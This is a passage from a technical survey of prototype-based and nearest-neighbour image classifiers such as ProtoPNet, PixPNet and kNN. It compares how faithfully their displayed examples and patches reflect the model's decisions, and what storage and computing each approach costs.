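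ProtoPNet's 3.8-point accuracy loss on cars is the largest in the table and the least certain. Peng and colleagues list ProtoPNet with projection at 79.2% on birds and 86.1% on cars, the same figures as in earlier papers that used a ResNet-34 backbone. Their own experiments used a ResNet-50. If they copied the older figures, the differences include the effect of a better backbone. Their ProtoPNet with a single prototype per car model reached 87.7%, more than the 86.1% listed for ten, which also suggests that the listed figure came from a weaker backbone. The true loss from projection could therefore be smaller than the 3.8 points reported for cars and the 0.6 points reported for birds.

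Re-fitting the last layer can recover some of the accuracy lost in projection, and Chen and colleagues report that this stage improves accuracy. The reason is easiest to see when projection shifts a prototype's scores by a similar amount on every photograph. If a head prototype used to score 3.93 on photographs of its species and now scores 3.26, raising its weight from 1 to about 1.2 restores its contribution. But if projection lowers the score to 3.26 on one photograph and raises it to 4.61 on another, no single weight can restore both. Re-fitting can then only find the best compromise over the whole training set.

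### Designs that narrow the gap

The most common remedy is to project several times, so that the rest of the network can adapt. ProtoPNet projects every tenth epoch (one epoch is one pass through the training photographs). For most designs, *Cosine Similarity is Almost All You Need (for Prototypical-Part Models)* (2026) follows each projection with a re-fit of the last layer and then another round of joint training, and can repeat this cycle up to 32 times. Each round of joint training lets the backbone arrange its embeddings around the projected prototypes.

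Projection requires more training, and its benefit lasts only until joint training resumes. The prototypes then move off their patches, and the backbone changes the patches' embeddings. Only the last projection matches the finished model's prototypes to real patches, and the backbone and prototypes must stay fixed after it.

The same move lowers the score less when the score is flatter near a perfect match, as cosine similarity is. If both vectors have a length of 1, squared distances of 0.02 and 0.04 correspond to cosines of 0.99 and 0.98. As a share of the difference in score between the clay-coloured and Brewer's sparrow heads, that drop is about 7% on the cosine scale and 27% on ProtoPNet's logarithmic scale. However, cosine similarity does not depend on the length of a latent patch, even if the backbone uses that length to encode how strongly a feature is present.

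*This Looks Better than That* (2024) found that cosine similarity also tended to be more accurate than Euclidean distance with all six backbones tested. Most of the benefit probably comes from rescaling every vector to the same length, not from projection. When the 2026 study rescaled the vectors but kept the logarithmic score, including its steep section, accuracy came within one percentage point of cosine similarity in five of six combinations of backbone and dataset.

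*Deformable ProtoPNet* (Donnelly, Barnett and Chen, 2021) narrows the gap by letting projection use positions between grid cells as well as the cells themselves. Each prototype consists of four or nine parts that can shift position from one photograph to the next, for example when a bird turns its head. When a part shifts to a position between cells, the network estimates an embedding there by blending the neighbouring cells. If projection allowed only whole cells, it would have to move each part away from the in-between position where it had learned to match.

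Their score requires every vector to have the same length, which ordinary blending would not preserve. Halfway between the cells (1, 0) and (0, 1), for example, the ordinary average is (0.5, 0.5), which has a length of 0.71. Their method instead averages the squares of the numbers and takes the square root, which gives (0.71, 0.71) and a length of 1.

This weakens the tie to the photograph, because the stored vector blends up to four cells and the backbone never produced it for any one of them. Projection must also take all parts of a prototype from the same photograph. This lets the user see them together on one bird, but some parts may have had a closer match in other photographs. The model reached 86.4% on uncropped CUB photographs, though a version whose parts couldn't shift did equally well. Donnelly and colleagues do not report accuracy before projection, so it is unknown how much the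 in-between positions narrow the gap.

### Prototypes that skip projection

Other designs leave the vector used for the decision unchanged and look up a training patch only for display. This avoids any loss of accuracy from projection, but the patch shown does not exactly match the prototype.

Peng and colleagues defend omitting projection from ProtoPNet. Without it, they found an average cosine similarity of 0.93 between a prototype and the nearest training patch, and they conclude that the patch is still a good picture of the prototype. But at the average distance of 1.36, ProtoPNet's own similarity score for the displayed patch would be about 0.43. The Brewer's sparrow prototype in Chen and colleagues' diagram scores higher, 1.447, against the head of a clay-coloured sparrow, which is a different species.

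The argument is much stronger for ProtoSolo, where the average distance is 0.01. Each of its prototypes is a 7 × 7 map of how strongly one of the network's 64 channels (positions in the list of numbers for a cell) responds across the photograph, rather than a latent patch. Only the best-matching prototype of each species counts towards that species' total. Peng and colleagues also checked where the displayed boxes fall. Without projection, 70% of prototypes had more than half of their box on the bird, compared with 61% with projection. This comparison doesn't test whether the patch inside the box matches the vector.

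AMP also skips projection. Jia and colleagues keep its prototype vectors at exact right angles to one another, and projection would probably break this, because the vectors of real training patches are unlikely to be exactly perpendicular. As a result, a prototype in AMP need not match the vector of any training patch.

Another option is to compute the prototypes from training patches instead of adjusting them freely during training. Zhu, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Image Classification via Non-parametric Part Prototype Learning*, use a frozen DINOv2 backbone, which was pretrained without labels. For each species, they sort the patches that show the bird into typically five groups of about equal size, with each patch in exactly one group. Each prototype is a running average of the patches in its group.

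The complete procedure reached 77.96% accuracy on CUB before any training of the backbone. Accuracy was 9.25% without the constraints and 64.29% without the removal of background patches. In a second stage, Zhu and colleagues hold the prototypes fixed, add a new block to the backbone and train it for five epochs, with one loss term that pulls each patch towards the average of its own group. The second stage raised accuracy to 91.02%.

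The averages come from real photographs, but they are not patches of any photograph. If a group contains heads facing left and heads facing right, its average may resemble neither. Zhu and colleagues display each prototype using the closest training patch, so the patch shown still differs from the prototype itself.

The second stage raises accuracy by 13 points but further weakens the prototypes' link to the training data. The stored averages come from the frozen backbone, while the finished classifier compares them with patches from the retrained one. The prototypes are therefore no longer exact averages of the patches that the classifier computes, although the loss term limits how far they drift from those averages.

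### Why a stored case has no gap

The kNN classifier stores each training photograph's own embedding, so there is nothing to project, no score changes, and no last layer needs re-fitting. Xu-Darme and colleagues exclude models with whole-image prototypes from their study because the relationship between the full image and its single vector is trivial.

Whole cases have no projection gap because the classifier stores their vectors instead of learning them. The size of the unit doesn't matter. Each prototype in ProtoEEGNet represents an entire one-second brain recording, but the network learns 12 prototypes for each of nine classes, defined by how many of eight specialists saw signs of epilepsy. It must then project them onto real recordings, just as ProtoPNet projects its prototypes of heads and wings onto real image patches. Conversely, a classifier that stored the latent patches of real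 photographs and never changed them would have no projection gap, although its units would be parts.

The claim that whole cases have no gap applies only to the vector, because the photograph on the screen can still differ from what the network received. Networks usually work on a small square version of each picture, commonly made by shrinking the photograph until its shorter side is 256 pixels and then cutting out the central 224 × 224 square. For a photograph of 500 × 375 pixels, this discards about 43% of the area. If the user sees the original, a tail or a second bird near the edge can look like evidence even though the network never received it. Showing the cropped version solves this.

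*This Looks Like That... Does it?* (2021) found that JPEG compression can sharply lower ProtoPNet's similarity scores, even when the patches look unchanged to a person. The experiment tested part-prototypes, and the effect may be weaker for whole-image embeddings, which average over 49 cells. But if a system computes its stored embeddings from original files and receives compressed copies as input, it could still rank the neighbours differently for reasons no user could see.

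A more serious mismatch arises when developers retrain the backbone but keep the old list of embeddings. Suppose the old network represented a photograph as (3, 4) and the new one represents it as (4, 3). The cosine distance between the photograph and its own stored embedding is now 0.04 when it should be zero, and distances to other photographs may change by more. The displayed neighbours would still be the ones that voted, but their embeddings under the new network might not be close to the input's. Zhu and colleagues' prototypes have the same problem after the second stage of training. Fixing it for a kNN classifier takes little computation, since developers only need to run the new backbone once over the 5,994 training photographs and store the results.

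With so few photographs, a computer can also compare the input with every one of them. Systems with many millions of images often use approximate search, which examines only part of the collection and sometimes misses a true neighbour. In a close vote, one miss can change the label. Suppose the 20 nearest photographs are nine clay-coloured sparrows, eight Brewer's sparrows and three chipping sparrows. If the search misses one clay-coloured sparrow and returns the next nearest photograph, a Brewer's sparrow, the vote becomes nine to eight in favour of Brewer's sparrow. The photographs shown would still be the ones used in the vote, but they would not be the 20 training photographs most similar to the input.

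## Evidence from the whole image and evidence from parts

A whole training example doesn't show the user which of its features mattered to the model, even when the stored embeddings match the photographs on the screen exactly. *Advancing Post-Hoc Case-Based Explanation with Feature Highlighting* (Kenny, Delaney and Keane, 2023) gives the example of a network that labelled a zebra "fence". The paper's method picked out the blue background and the grassy field, whereas a user who saw the zebra next to a whole photograph of a fence would probably blame the stripes, which look like bars. The ibex labelled "parachute" is an easier case, because the shared sky is obvious.

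A part-prototype narrows down the location of the evidence, but the match could still rest on colour, shape or texture. *This Looks Like Those* notes that earlier models compare the input with a single training patch, which often makes the underlying concept hard to identify. Its method, ProtoConcepts, therefore shows several patches for each prototype. If these were a red breast, a red crown and a red wing, the user could infer that colour was the common factor.

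### Splitting a whole-image similarity into patch pairs

The kNN classifier averages the 49 latent patches of each photograph, but this doesn't prevent anyone from tracing a similarity back to them. Let z₁ to z₄₉ be the latent patches of the input and w₁ to w₄₉ those of a training photograph, with averages f and g. A dot product of two sums equals the sum of all the dot products between their terms, so

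f · g = (1/2401) Σᵢ Σⱼ zᵢ · wⱼ

The right-hand side is the mean over all 49 × 49 = 2,401 pairs of one input patch and one training patch. Dividing by ‖f‖ ‖g‖ gives the cosine similarity, so each pair contributes zᵢ · wⱼ / (2401 ‖f‖ ‖g‖) to it. In a ResNet-50, the last operation before averaging sets negative values in the latent patches to zero, so no contribution is negative and each pair has a well-defined share of the total.

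Suppose that each photograph has only two latent patches with two numbers each, where the first number responds to brown streaks and the second to blue. The input is a sparrow against the sky, with a head patch (4, 0) and a sky patch (0, 6). Training photograph A shows a bluish bird of another species against the sky, with a head patch (2, 2) and a sky patch (0, 4). The averages are (2, 3) and (1, 3), and their dot product is 2 + 9 = 11. The 2 × 2 = 4 pairs give the same result:

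| Input patch | Patch of photograph A | Dot product | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head | Head | 8 | 18% |
| Head | Sky | 0 | 0% |
| Sky | Head | 12 | 27% |
| Sky | Sky | 24 | 55% |

The four dot products add up to 44, so their average is 11. The cosine similarity is 0.96, and more than half of it comes from matching sky with sky.

Training photograph B shows the correct species on a streaky brown twig, with a head patch (4, 0) and a twig patch (2, 0). The head patch is identical to the input's, but the whole photograph's cosine similarity to the input is only 0.55. The kNN classifier therefore ranks A first, mainly because of the sky, as the split shows.

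Displaying only the five pairs that contribute most would probably leave out more than half of the similarity. Five pairs are 0.2% of the 2,401, and to supply half of the similarity, they would have to contribute about 480 times as much on average as the others. This is unlikely because neighbouring latent patches overlap in what they represent, so a matching head usually raises the contributions of many pairs at once.

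The five most similar pairs may not be the five that contribute most either. In the example, photograph A's head–head and sky–head pairs have the same cosine similarity, 0.71, but their dot products are 8 and 12 because the sky patch has a longer vector than the head patch.

The split can also produce a map of the input. Input patch i contributes a total of zᵢ · g / (49 ‖f‖ ‖g‖) over all 49 patches of the training photograph. These contributions form a 7 × 7 map whose values sum exactly to the cosine similarity. Each map explains the similarity to only one training photograph, so a user would have to compare the maps for A and B to see why A outranked B.

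### Why a part is hard to draw

The split is exact for latent patches, but the user looks at pixels, and the network computes each latent patch from a much larger area than the square it lines up with. The pixels that can influence a latent patch are called its receptive field. Carmichael, Lohit and colleagues (2023) calculate in *Pixel-Grounded Prototypical Part Networks* that most backbones in earlier part-prototype models have an average receptive field of 100% of the image, so every latent patch can depend on every pixel. The smallest average they found was about 70%, for a network called VGG19. The "sky" patch in the example could therefore contain information about the bird.

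The usual display doesn't take the receptive field into account. ProtoPNet draws its box from the enlarged 7 × 7 map of scores, and ProtoTree does the same after setting every score except the highest to zero. Both assume that a cell in the upper left of the grid represents the upper left of the photograph. Carmichael and colleagues object that nothing in the calculation guarantees this. If a network swapped the rows and columns of its grid, the scores would be the same, but the boxes would move. They add that the box can stretch across unrelated areas if several cells have similar top scores, and that the smooth enlarged map suggests pixel-level precision that 49 scores can't provide.

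In practice, a cell usually depends mostly on the pixels near it, so it takes experiments to find out how wrong the display is. Two groups have tested this by changing pixels and observing the effect on the scores.

### Tests that delete and restore pixels

In *Sanity checks for patch visualisation in prototype-based image classification* (2023), Xu-Darme, Quénot and colleagues blacked out the pixels that a display method ranked as most important, in steps of 0.1% of the photograph, up to 2%. After each step, they recomputed the similarity score at the same grid cell and divided it by the original score. If the method had found the right pixels, this ratio should fall quickly.

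They compared the enlarged map with two methods that work backwards through the network from the score to the pixels. SmoothGrads measures how sensitive the score is to each pixel, averaged over ten noisy copies of the photograph. Prototypical Relevance Propagation (PRP) divides the score among the inputs of each layer in turn until it reaches the pixels. A fourth method ranked the pixels at random. The table gives the average ratio for models with a ResNet-50 backbone on CUB. A lower ratio is better.

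| Model and patch | Enlarged map | SmoothGrads | PRP | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet, prototype | 0.39 | 0.37 | 0.31 | 0.77 |
| ProtoPNet, test photograph | 0.71 | 0.66 | 0.61 | 0.93 |
| ProtoTree, prototype | 0.98 | 0.91 | 0.78 | 0.99 |
| ProtoTree, test photograph | 0.95 | 0.82 | 0.65 | 0.98 |

ProtoTree's enlarged map was hardly better than choosing pixels at random. ProtoPNet's map did much better, but Xu-Darme and colleagues had cropped the photographs for ProtoPNet to the box around the bird. The bird fills more of a cropped photograph, so even a random guess is less likely to miss it.

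Comparing ProtoPNet's ratios with ProtoTree's is misleading, because their scores fall by different amounts for the same change in distance. A prototype has a distance of zero from its own source photograph. If deleting pixels raises the squared distance to 0.1, ProtoPNet's score drops from 9.21 to 2.40, or 26% of its original value. ProtoTree's score, e to the power of minus the squared distance, falls only to 90% of its original value.

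When Xu-Darme and colleagues extended the deletion to 10% of the photograph, using PRP, the ratio for ProtoPNet's prototypes fell below 0.2 before 2% of the pixels were deleted. For ProtoTree's prototypes, and for those of a ProtoPNet with a VGG19 backbone, about 7% had to be deleted. They take these percentages as the approximate size of the area that matters, and suggest that ProtoTree's area is larger because its species share prototypes. ProtoTree's flatter score could also explain some of the difference. Under either explanation, the score depends mainly on an area far smaller than the theoretical receptive field.

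They also used the bird outlines that come with CUB to check whether the displayed patches showed the bird, and counted a patch as irrelevant if less than 5% of it overlapped the bird. With the enlarged map, 35.4% of ProtoTree's prototypes and 51.9% of the matching patches in test photographs were irrelevant. With PRP, both figures fell to 0.5%, and only one prototype was irrelevant. In one example, the enlarged map seems to show the model comparing tree branches, while the other two methods show that it also used the bird.

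A user of the original display would have wrongly concluded that ProtoTree often relies on the background. The opposite mistake is also possible, as in earlier work cited by Xu-Darme and colleagues, where ProtoPNet's display hid a model's reliance on an artefact, such as a watermark, that happened to occur in one class. They warn that Deformable ProtoPNet, ProtoPool and two other designs inherited ProtoPNet's code for drawing patches and may have the same problem. Counts of how many boxes fall on the bird, such as those in Peng and colleagues' comparison of prototypes with and without projection, measure the drawing method as well as the model.

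### Limiting what a latent patch can depend on

PRP estimates which pixels mattered. Carmichael and colleagues instead change the network to limit how many pixels can affect each latent patch. Their model, PixPNet, uses a backbone that stops at an earlier layer, where receptive fields are smaller. An algorithm calculates the exact receptive field of every cell, and the display marks that region. In a heat map, each pixel receives the highest score of any cell whose receptive field contains it.

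They tested the displays in the opposite direction from Xu-Darme and colleagues. Starting from an image of random noise, they restored the photograph's pixels one at a time, in the order given by the heat map, and recorded how many it took to recover the original similarity score. If the map is right, the number should be close to the size of the receptive field or below it. These are the results for five of the ten backbones they tested on uncropped CUB photographs:

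| Backbone | Average receptive field | Accuracy | Pixels needed, enlarged map | Pixels needed, receptive-field map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG13, fourth pooling layer | 9.7% | 75.3% | 84.1% | 13.0% |
| VGG19, fourth pooling layer | 22.8% | 77.1% | 99.9% | 21.4% |
| VGG16, fifth pooling layer | 52.5% | 79.8% | 55.5% | 32.0% |
| VGG19, fifth pooling layer | 70.4% | 80.1% | 92.9% | 43.4% |
| ResNet-50, third block | 69.8% | 76.6% | 97.8% | 72.8% |

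The receptive-field map needed fewer pixels than the enlarged map on all ten backbones. The size of its advantage varies with the measure, because full recovery can depend on the last few pixels. A second measure uses the whole recovery curve, and a good map scores about 1 on it. The first backbone in the table scored 0.97 with the receptive-field map and 0.88 with the enlarged map.

PRP did badly in this test. On the ResNet-50, it needed all the pixels to recover the score, and its recovery curve was worse than the enlarged map's (0.34 against 0.42). Xu-Darme and colleagues had found PRP the most faithful method on a ResNet-50, but they used different images. Their test deleted at most 2% of a photograph, which leaves it largely natural, while this one used a mixture of noise and restored pixels, which is unlike anything in the training data. The small deletions are therefore better evidence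 about ordinary photographs, though they can't show whether a map ranked the remaining 98% of the pixels correctly. In both tests, at least one alternative beat the enlarged map on every network.

Carmichael and colleagues also measured whether a prototype lands on the same annotated body part, such as the beak, in at least 80% of the photographs of its species. With the first backbone in the table, 66.9% of prototypes passed under the receptive-field map and 48.1% under the enlarged map. They acknowledge a weakness in the measure: it places a 72 × 72 pixel box around every match, whatever the network's receptive field.

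Smaller receptive fields reduce accuracy. The first backbone in the table has an average field about the size of a 70 × 70 pixel square, which could frame a head, but its accuracy is about five points lower than that of VGG19 at the fifth pooling layer. PixPNet's most accurate version, at 81.8%, has a receptive field of 100%, so an accurate box would have to surround the entire photograph. Carmichael and colleagues describe PixPNet as the only part-prototype network that truly locates object parts, but that claim fits only the versions with small fields.

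Only pixels inside the receptive field can have affected the score, and some of those may not have. PRP can single out a smaller region, but it doesn't guarantee that the rest of the field is irrelevant.

### Re-ranking whole photographs by their patches

A classifier can use both whole images and parts by retrieving whole photographs and then comparing them with the input image patch by patch. Nguyen and colleagues built two such classifiers, EMD-Corr and CHM-Corr. Both first retrieve the 50 nearest training photographs by the kNN classifier's whole-image similarity. They then re-rank these 50 using only five pairs of patches per photograph, and the 20 highest-ranked photographs vote on the label.

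EMD-Corr takes its name from the earth mover's distance. It treats each latent patch of the input as a pile of earth and each latent patch of the training photograph as a hole. The size of each pile or hole depends on the patch's cross-correlation, which is its similarity to the other photograph's average embedding. The algorithm multiplies the amount of earth moved between each pair of patches by their cosine distance, and fills the holes in the way that makes the sum of these products smallest. Most of the earth therefore moves between important patches that resemble each other. Earlier versions of the method added up the products for all 2,401 pairs, but EMD-Corr uses only the five pairs with the most earth moved between them.

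CHM-Corr first uses a separate network, trained to find corresponding points in two pictures, to assign each of the 49 input patches a partner in the training photograph. It then computes the cosine similarity between each input patch and the training photograph's average embedding, and keeps the patches above 0.55. These similarities resemble the 7 × 7 map from the exact split, except that cosine similarity ignores the length of each patch's embedding. Finally, CHM-Corr adds up the five highest cosine similarities between the remaining patches and their partners.

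The screen shows up to five whole photographs of the predicted class, each with its five matched patches marked. Nguyen and colleagues chose five pairs because 9, 16 or 25 made the picture too crowded and three gave users too little information. The re-ranking score is computed from these five pairs alone, whereas the five largest terms of the kNN similarity account for only part of that similarity. The retrieval step still depends on all 2,401 pairs, so if the sky keeps every photograph of an ibex out of the first 50, the re-ranking can't recover one.

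For the ibex in the sky, the list did include enough suitable photographs. CHM-Corr matched mostly features of the animal and labelled it correctly. In another example, a picture of a hen contained a pattern designed to make networks label images "toaster". The kNN classifier labelled the picture "toaster", but EMD-Corr compared patches of the head and neck and labelled the hen correctly.

In the two-patch example, however, using the best single pair would not have solved the problem. Two sky patches match perfectly for photograph A and two heads match perfectly for photograph B, so both photographs would have a cosine similarity of 1. A matching rule needs to decide which patches are important, and the ones it chooses need not be on the object. On CUB, the automatically chosen patches sometimes included background, yet they gave better accuracy than the patches Nguyen and colleagues specified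 by hand at the beak, tail and other body parts.

The examples suggest that comparing patches should help most with unusual pictures. Nguyen and colleagues tested this on ImageNet and four altered or unusual versions of it. Adversarial Patch contains pictures with the toaster pattern added, and DAmageNet contains pictures with small pixel changes designed to fool networks. ImageNet-R is mostly artwork, from cartoons to video-game images, and ImageNet-Sketch consists of black-and-white drawings. All four classifiers used the same ResNet-50 backbone. The table shows their accuracy in per cent.

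| Test set | ResNet-50 | kNN | EMD-Corr | CHM-Corr |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 76.13 | 74.77 | 74.93 | 74.40 |
| Adversarial Patch | 55.04 | 59.30 | 59.43 | 59.86 |
| DAmageNet | 5.93 | 7.59 | 8.16 | 8.10 |
| ImageNet-R | 36.17 | 36.18 | 37.75 | 37.62 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 24.09 | 24.72 | 25.36 | 25.61 |

On Adversarial Patch, nearly all the improvement over the ResNet-50 comes from voting among neighbours. The kNN classifier gains 4.26 points, while EMD-Corr adds only another 0.13 points (65 of the 50,000 pictures) and CHM-Corr adds 0.56. The hen example is therefore a poor guide to how often patch matching corrects errors caused by the toaster pattern. On ImageNet-R, by contrast, the kNN classifier does no better than the ResNet-50, and re-ranking adds about 1.5 points. Comparing patches may help there because a drawing can share details with a photograph even when the overall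 pictures look different.

Even with these gains, EMD-Corr mislabels about 92% of DAmageNet and 75% of the sketches. Both classifiers are also much slower than the ResNet-50 because they compare patches for 50 photographs per input. The marked patches helped people judge labels for birds but made no significant difference for everyday objects.

### Neighbours in a space of part scores

ProtoKNN, from *This Looks like It Rather than That* (Ukai and colleagues, 2023), combines the two units in the opposite order. It first scores a picture against the part-prototypes and then classifies it by its nearest neighbours, the labelled pictures with the most similar scores. Ukai and colleagues developed it because ProtoPNet's training is designed for a weighted sum with a fixed list of classes, which makes ProtoPNet hard to use when pictures of unknown classes can appear.

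Suppose there are only three prototypes, for a striped crown, a streaked breast and a yellow wing, and the input scores 3.9, 2.1 and 0.4 on them. A training photograph scoring 3.7, 2.0 and 0.5 would be a close neighbour, and one scoring 0.6, 2.2 and 3.8 would be far away. The evidence is then a whole photograph, but the comparison is based on named parts. If the distance is the sum of the squared differences, it splits exactly into three terms, one for each prototype, instead of one for each of 2,401 pairs. For the first photograph, the distance is 0.04 + 0.01 + 0.01 = 0.06.

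A developer can add a species to such a classifier by storing photographs of it with their prototype scores, as with an ordinary kNN classifier. The existing prototypes must still detect the features that distinguish the new species. If none responds to a red eye ring, two species that differ only in that feature will have almost the same scores. Ukai and colleagues report results competitive with a state-of-the-art method on several datasets.

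### Marking the matching regions on whole cases

Kenny and colleagues leave the classifier unchanged and add highlighting afterwards. Their first algorithm works for convolutional networks such as ResNet-50, which keep a grid of latent patches. It marks the cell of the input that contributed most to the predicted label, retrieves the 50 nearest training photographs, and searches their cells for the one closest to the marked cell. It considers only cells at least a fifth as important as the most important cell in the same photograph, because otherwise the closest match could be a cell that had almost no effect on how the network classified that photograph.

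To measure importance, they recommend class activation mapping (CAM). In a ResNet-50, the score for a class is a weighted sum of the components of the averaged embedding, so it splits exactly into 49 contributions, one per cell, by the same algebra as the patch pairs. CAM displays these contributions. The highlighted cell in the input is therefore a real part of the calculation, although it is usually drawn as a box, which has the problems described above, and the training photograph is still only a post-hoc neighbour.

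The second algorithm also works for networks without such a grid. It divides the picture into about 30 superpixels, which are irregular regions of similar pixels. It measures how important a region of a training photograph is by hiding everything else and reading the network's score for the class. It then enlarges each important region to full-picture size, computes its embedding and looks for the closest match to the input's region. An explanation takes about 60 seconds on an ordinary processor, compared with two seconds for the first algorithm.

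Kenny and colleagues tested both halves of the display. For the input, they hid the highlighted region or kept only that region, and measured the change in the score for the predicted class. CAM did best overall. But on ImageNet, hiding a small region changed the score little regardless of the method used to select it, probably because many ImageNet pictures contain several objects that support the label. Showing only a few parts of such a picture gives an incomplete explanation even if the parts are correctly located.

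For the training photographs, researchers covered the regions that the superpixel algorithm had marked as important in the neighbours, then trained the network for a further 2,500 steps. Accuracy on an earlier version of the bird dataset fell to 45.86%, compared with 61.55% when they covered random regions. On ImageNet, accuracy was 65.68% with the important regions covered and 68.41% with random regions covered. The important regions therefore contained features the network needed. But this test covered every region with a positive contribution, about two-thirds of each picture on ImageNet, so it supports the method of finding regions more than the single box that a user sees.

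### Voting feature by feature

*COMiX* (Sivaprasad, Kangin and colleagues, 2025) makes the highlighted regions part of the decision. It uses a B-cos network, whose calculation for any one input reduces to a single table of weights applied to the pixels. Each number in the embedding is therefore an exact weighted sum of pixels, so the method can map how much each pixel contributes to it without enlarging a coarse grid of features or working backwards to estimate importance.

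The classifier first gives the input a provisional label, taken from the nearest training image. It then selects the few positions in the embedding that are most informative about that label and, for each position, finds the training images whose values are closest to the input's. It predicts the most common label among these images. The user sees the image region corresponding to each position, in both the input and the matching training image.

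A neighbour in this scheme has to match the input on only one number in the embedding, so two pictures can count as close even if they differ on all the others. Sivaprasad and colleagues prove that two inputs with the same explanation receive the same prediction, but they assume that every vote agrees with the provisional label. The theorem therefore doesn't cover divided votes, such as one of their examples in which seven Bombay cats and a boxer dog appear as evidence for "Bombay cat".

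COMiX's results on pixel tests are also mixed. Adding the most important pixels first gave it a score of 0.74, against 0.49 for the best of six post-hoc methods. Removing them first gave it 0.121, slightly worse than all six, which scored 0.110 to 0.118 (lower is better). The maps seem good at finding enough evidence for a label, but removing that evidence leaves other evidence behind.

### The same choice for a table of numbers

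The choice between a whole case and its parts also arises for tabular data, where each example is a record with named features. Karolczak and Stefanowski (2026), in *Alike Parts*, explain a random forest, a classifier that combines many decision trees, by showing the stored record most similar to the input and marking the features that were important to the forest's prediction for both records. In an example about apples, ripeness had importance scores of 3.65 for the input and 3.16 for the stored record, so the method marked it, along with sweetness and size. Crunchiness scored 1.38 for the input but zero for the stored record, so it stayed unmarked. Marking parts is simple in tabular data because each feature is a separate, named column. The method still shows the unmarked features because deleting them could send the stored record down different branches of the trees and change its class.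 Karolczak and Stefanowski have not yet tested whether the marks help people.

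## How many examples are stored, and what fewer cost

A classifier that explains by examples has three different sizes: the number of examples it stores, the number that enter a decision and the number on the user's screen. On CUB, the kNN classifier and four part-prototype models compare as follows:

| Classifier | Stored | Enter one decision | On the screen |
|---|---|---|---|
| kNN | 5,994 photographs | The 20 nearest | Up to five |
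| ProtoPNet | 2,000 part-prototypes | All 2,000, through weighted scores | Ten or more |
| ProtoTree | At most 511 | At most nine | The same ones |
| ProtoPool | 202 | All 202, through ten slots per species | Up to ten |
| PIP-Net | 768 or 2,048, depending on the backbone | All with a non-zero weight | About ten |

ProtoTree stores at most 511 prototypes. Its binary tree has one prototype at each branching point and at most nine branching points on any path, so it has at most 2⁹ − 1 = 511 branching points in total.

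The figures in the middle column depend on which prototypes are counted as entering a decision. Schlinge and colleagues retrained three of these models with the same ResNet-50 backbone and counted, for each photograph, the prototypes that scored more than a tenth as high as the best match. The average count was 1,348 for ProtoPNet, 168 for ProtoPool and 68 for PIP-Net. On ProtoPNet's logarithmic scale, this threshold includes very weak matches. If the best match scores 4, a prototype that scores 0.4 has a squared distance more than a hundred times as large as the best match's.

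Most of these prototypes have almost no effect on any one species. In the same experiment, 99.3% of ProtoPNet's 400,000 last-layer weights ended up at practically zero, leaving about 2,800, or 14 per species. A species' total therefore depends on about 14 scores, but the label depends on comparing the totals for all 200 species. These counts don't establish whether the units shown on the screen would be enough to determine the label.

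### Storage and computing time

ProtoPNet has 2,000 prototypes, about a third of the number of training photographs (5,994). But each prototype stands for a patch, and the photographs contain 5,994 × 49 = 293,706 latent patches, so the network keeps about one prototype for every 147 patches.

A computer normally uses four bytes per number, so the two stores take up

- kNN classifier: 5,994 × 2,048 × 4 bytes ≈ 49 MB
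- ProtoPNet, with 128 numbers per prototype: 2,000 × 128 × 4 bytes ≈ 1 MB

The kNN store is 48 times as large as ProtoPNet's prototypes, mostly because its vectors are 16 times as long. ProtoPNet's last layer adds 1.6 MB, more than the prototypes take up. Both stores are smaller than the ResNet-50 backbone, at about 94 MB, and the photographs needed for the display. At 100 KB each, the 5,994 training photographs would take about 600 MB, while ProtoPNet's prototypes come from at most 2,000 photographs, which would take at most 200 MB.

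The difference becomes important with more data. Embeddings of ImageNet's 1.28 million or so training images take about 10 GB. A ProtoPNet with ten prototypes for each of the 1,000 classes would need about 5 MB for the prototypes and 40 MB for the last layer.

Storing fewer examples would save time on ImageNet but doesn't on CUB. On CUB, the kNN classifier compares the input with 5,994 vectors of 2,048 numbers, which takes about 12.3 million multiplications. ProtoPNet computes 98,000 distances between vectors of 128 numbers, which takes about 12.5 million. Both are negligible beside the roughly four billion multiplications in the backbone. On ImageNet, the kNN comparison would take about 2.6 billion multiplications and the ProtoPNet comparison about 63 million.

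### What a small fixed set allows

A person can look through a small set before anyone uses the model. At ten seconds per item, ProtoPool's 202 prototypes take 34 minutes, ProtoPNet's 2,000 take five and a half hours, and the 5,994 photographs take almost 17 hours. The ImageNet training set would take about five months without a break. *Overlooked and Underutilized* (Karolczak and Stefanowski, 2026), a paper on tabular data, warns that with a fixed number of prototypes per class, the total grows in proportion to the number of classes, and that a lay user can hold only a few in mind.

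A person who finds a bad prototype can also remove it, although simply deleting it may lower accuracy. Donnelly, McTavish and colleagues (2025), in *Rashomon Sets for Prototypical-Part Networks*, use the fact that many different last layers work almost equally well. They freeze the backbone and the prototypes and let each prototype count only towards its own species, which leaves 2,000 adjustable weights on CUB. Near the best weights w*, the loss is approximately

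loss(w) ≈ loss(w*) + ½ (w − w*)ᵀ H (w − w*)

where H is a 2,000 × 2,000 table that describes how fast the loss rises as the weights move away from w*. All weights whose loss stays below a chosen limit form an ellipsoid, a stretched ball in 2,000 dimensions. To remove a prototype, the program takes the slice of the ellipsoid where that prototype's weight is zero. If there is no such slice, no acceptable last layer can do without the prototype, and the user learns this straight away.

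Limiting each prototype to its own species is what makes the calculation practical. With all 400,000 weights, the table H would take up 640 GB, compared with 16 MB for 2,000 weights. (The paper's own figures, 5.12 terabytes and 128 megabytes, are eight times too high, apparently because they count bits as bytes.)

Donnelly and colleagues tested the method on three datasets with six backbones each. Computing the ellipsoid took less than 20 minutes in every case, and removing up to 100 randomly chosen prototypes did not reduce test accuracy. Accuracy did fall when they set the removed prototypes' weights to zero and changed nothing else. Re-fitting all the remaining weights after each removal also preserved accuracy, so the ellipsoid's main advantage is speed. In one example, removing a prototype roughly doubled the weight of another. If no acceptable model meets a user's demands, the program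 adds randomly chosen latent patches from the training photographs as new prototypes. Because these prototypes are actual training patches, they have no projection gap.

Deleting a photograph from a kNN classifier takes no calculation, but it affects only inputs near that photograph. To stop the classifier from labelling an ibex "parachute" because of the sky, a developer might have to delete most of the photographs of parachutes against a blue sky, which also help it recognise real parachutes. If a part-prototype model had a blue-sky prototype, the developer could remove just that prototype.

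Storing fewer real examples can also protect privacy, which matters far more for medical scans than for pictures of birds. Karolczak and Stefanowski point out that showing real records as prototypes makes it easier to tell whether a person's data were in the training set, or to link the record to other data. A smaller set exposes fewer people but shows their records repeatedly. Karolczak and Stefanowski recommend synthetic prototypes, which would lose the direct tie to a real example that projection provides.

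### What a small set leaves out

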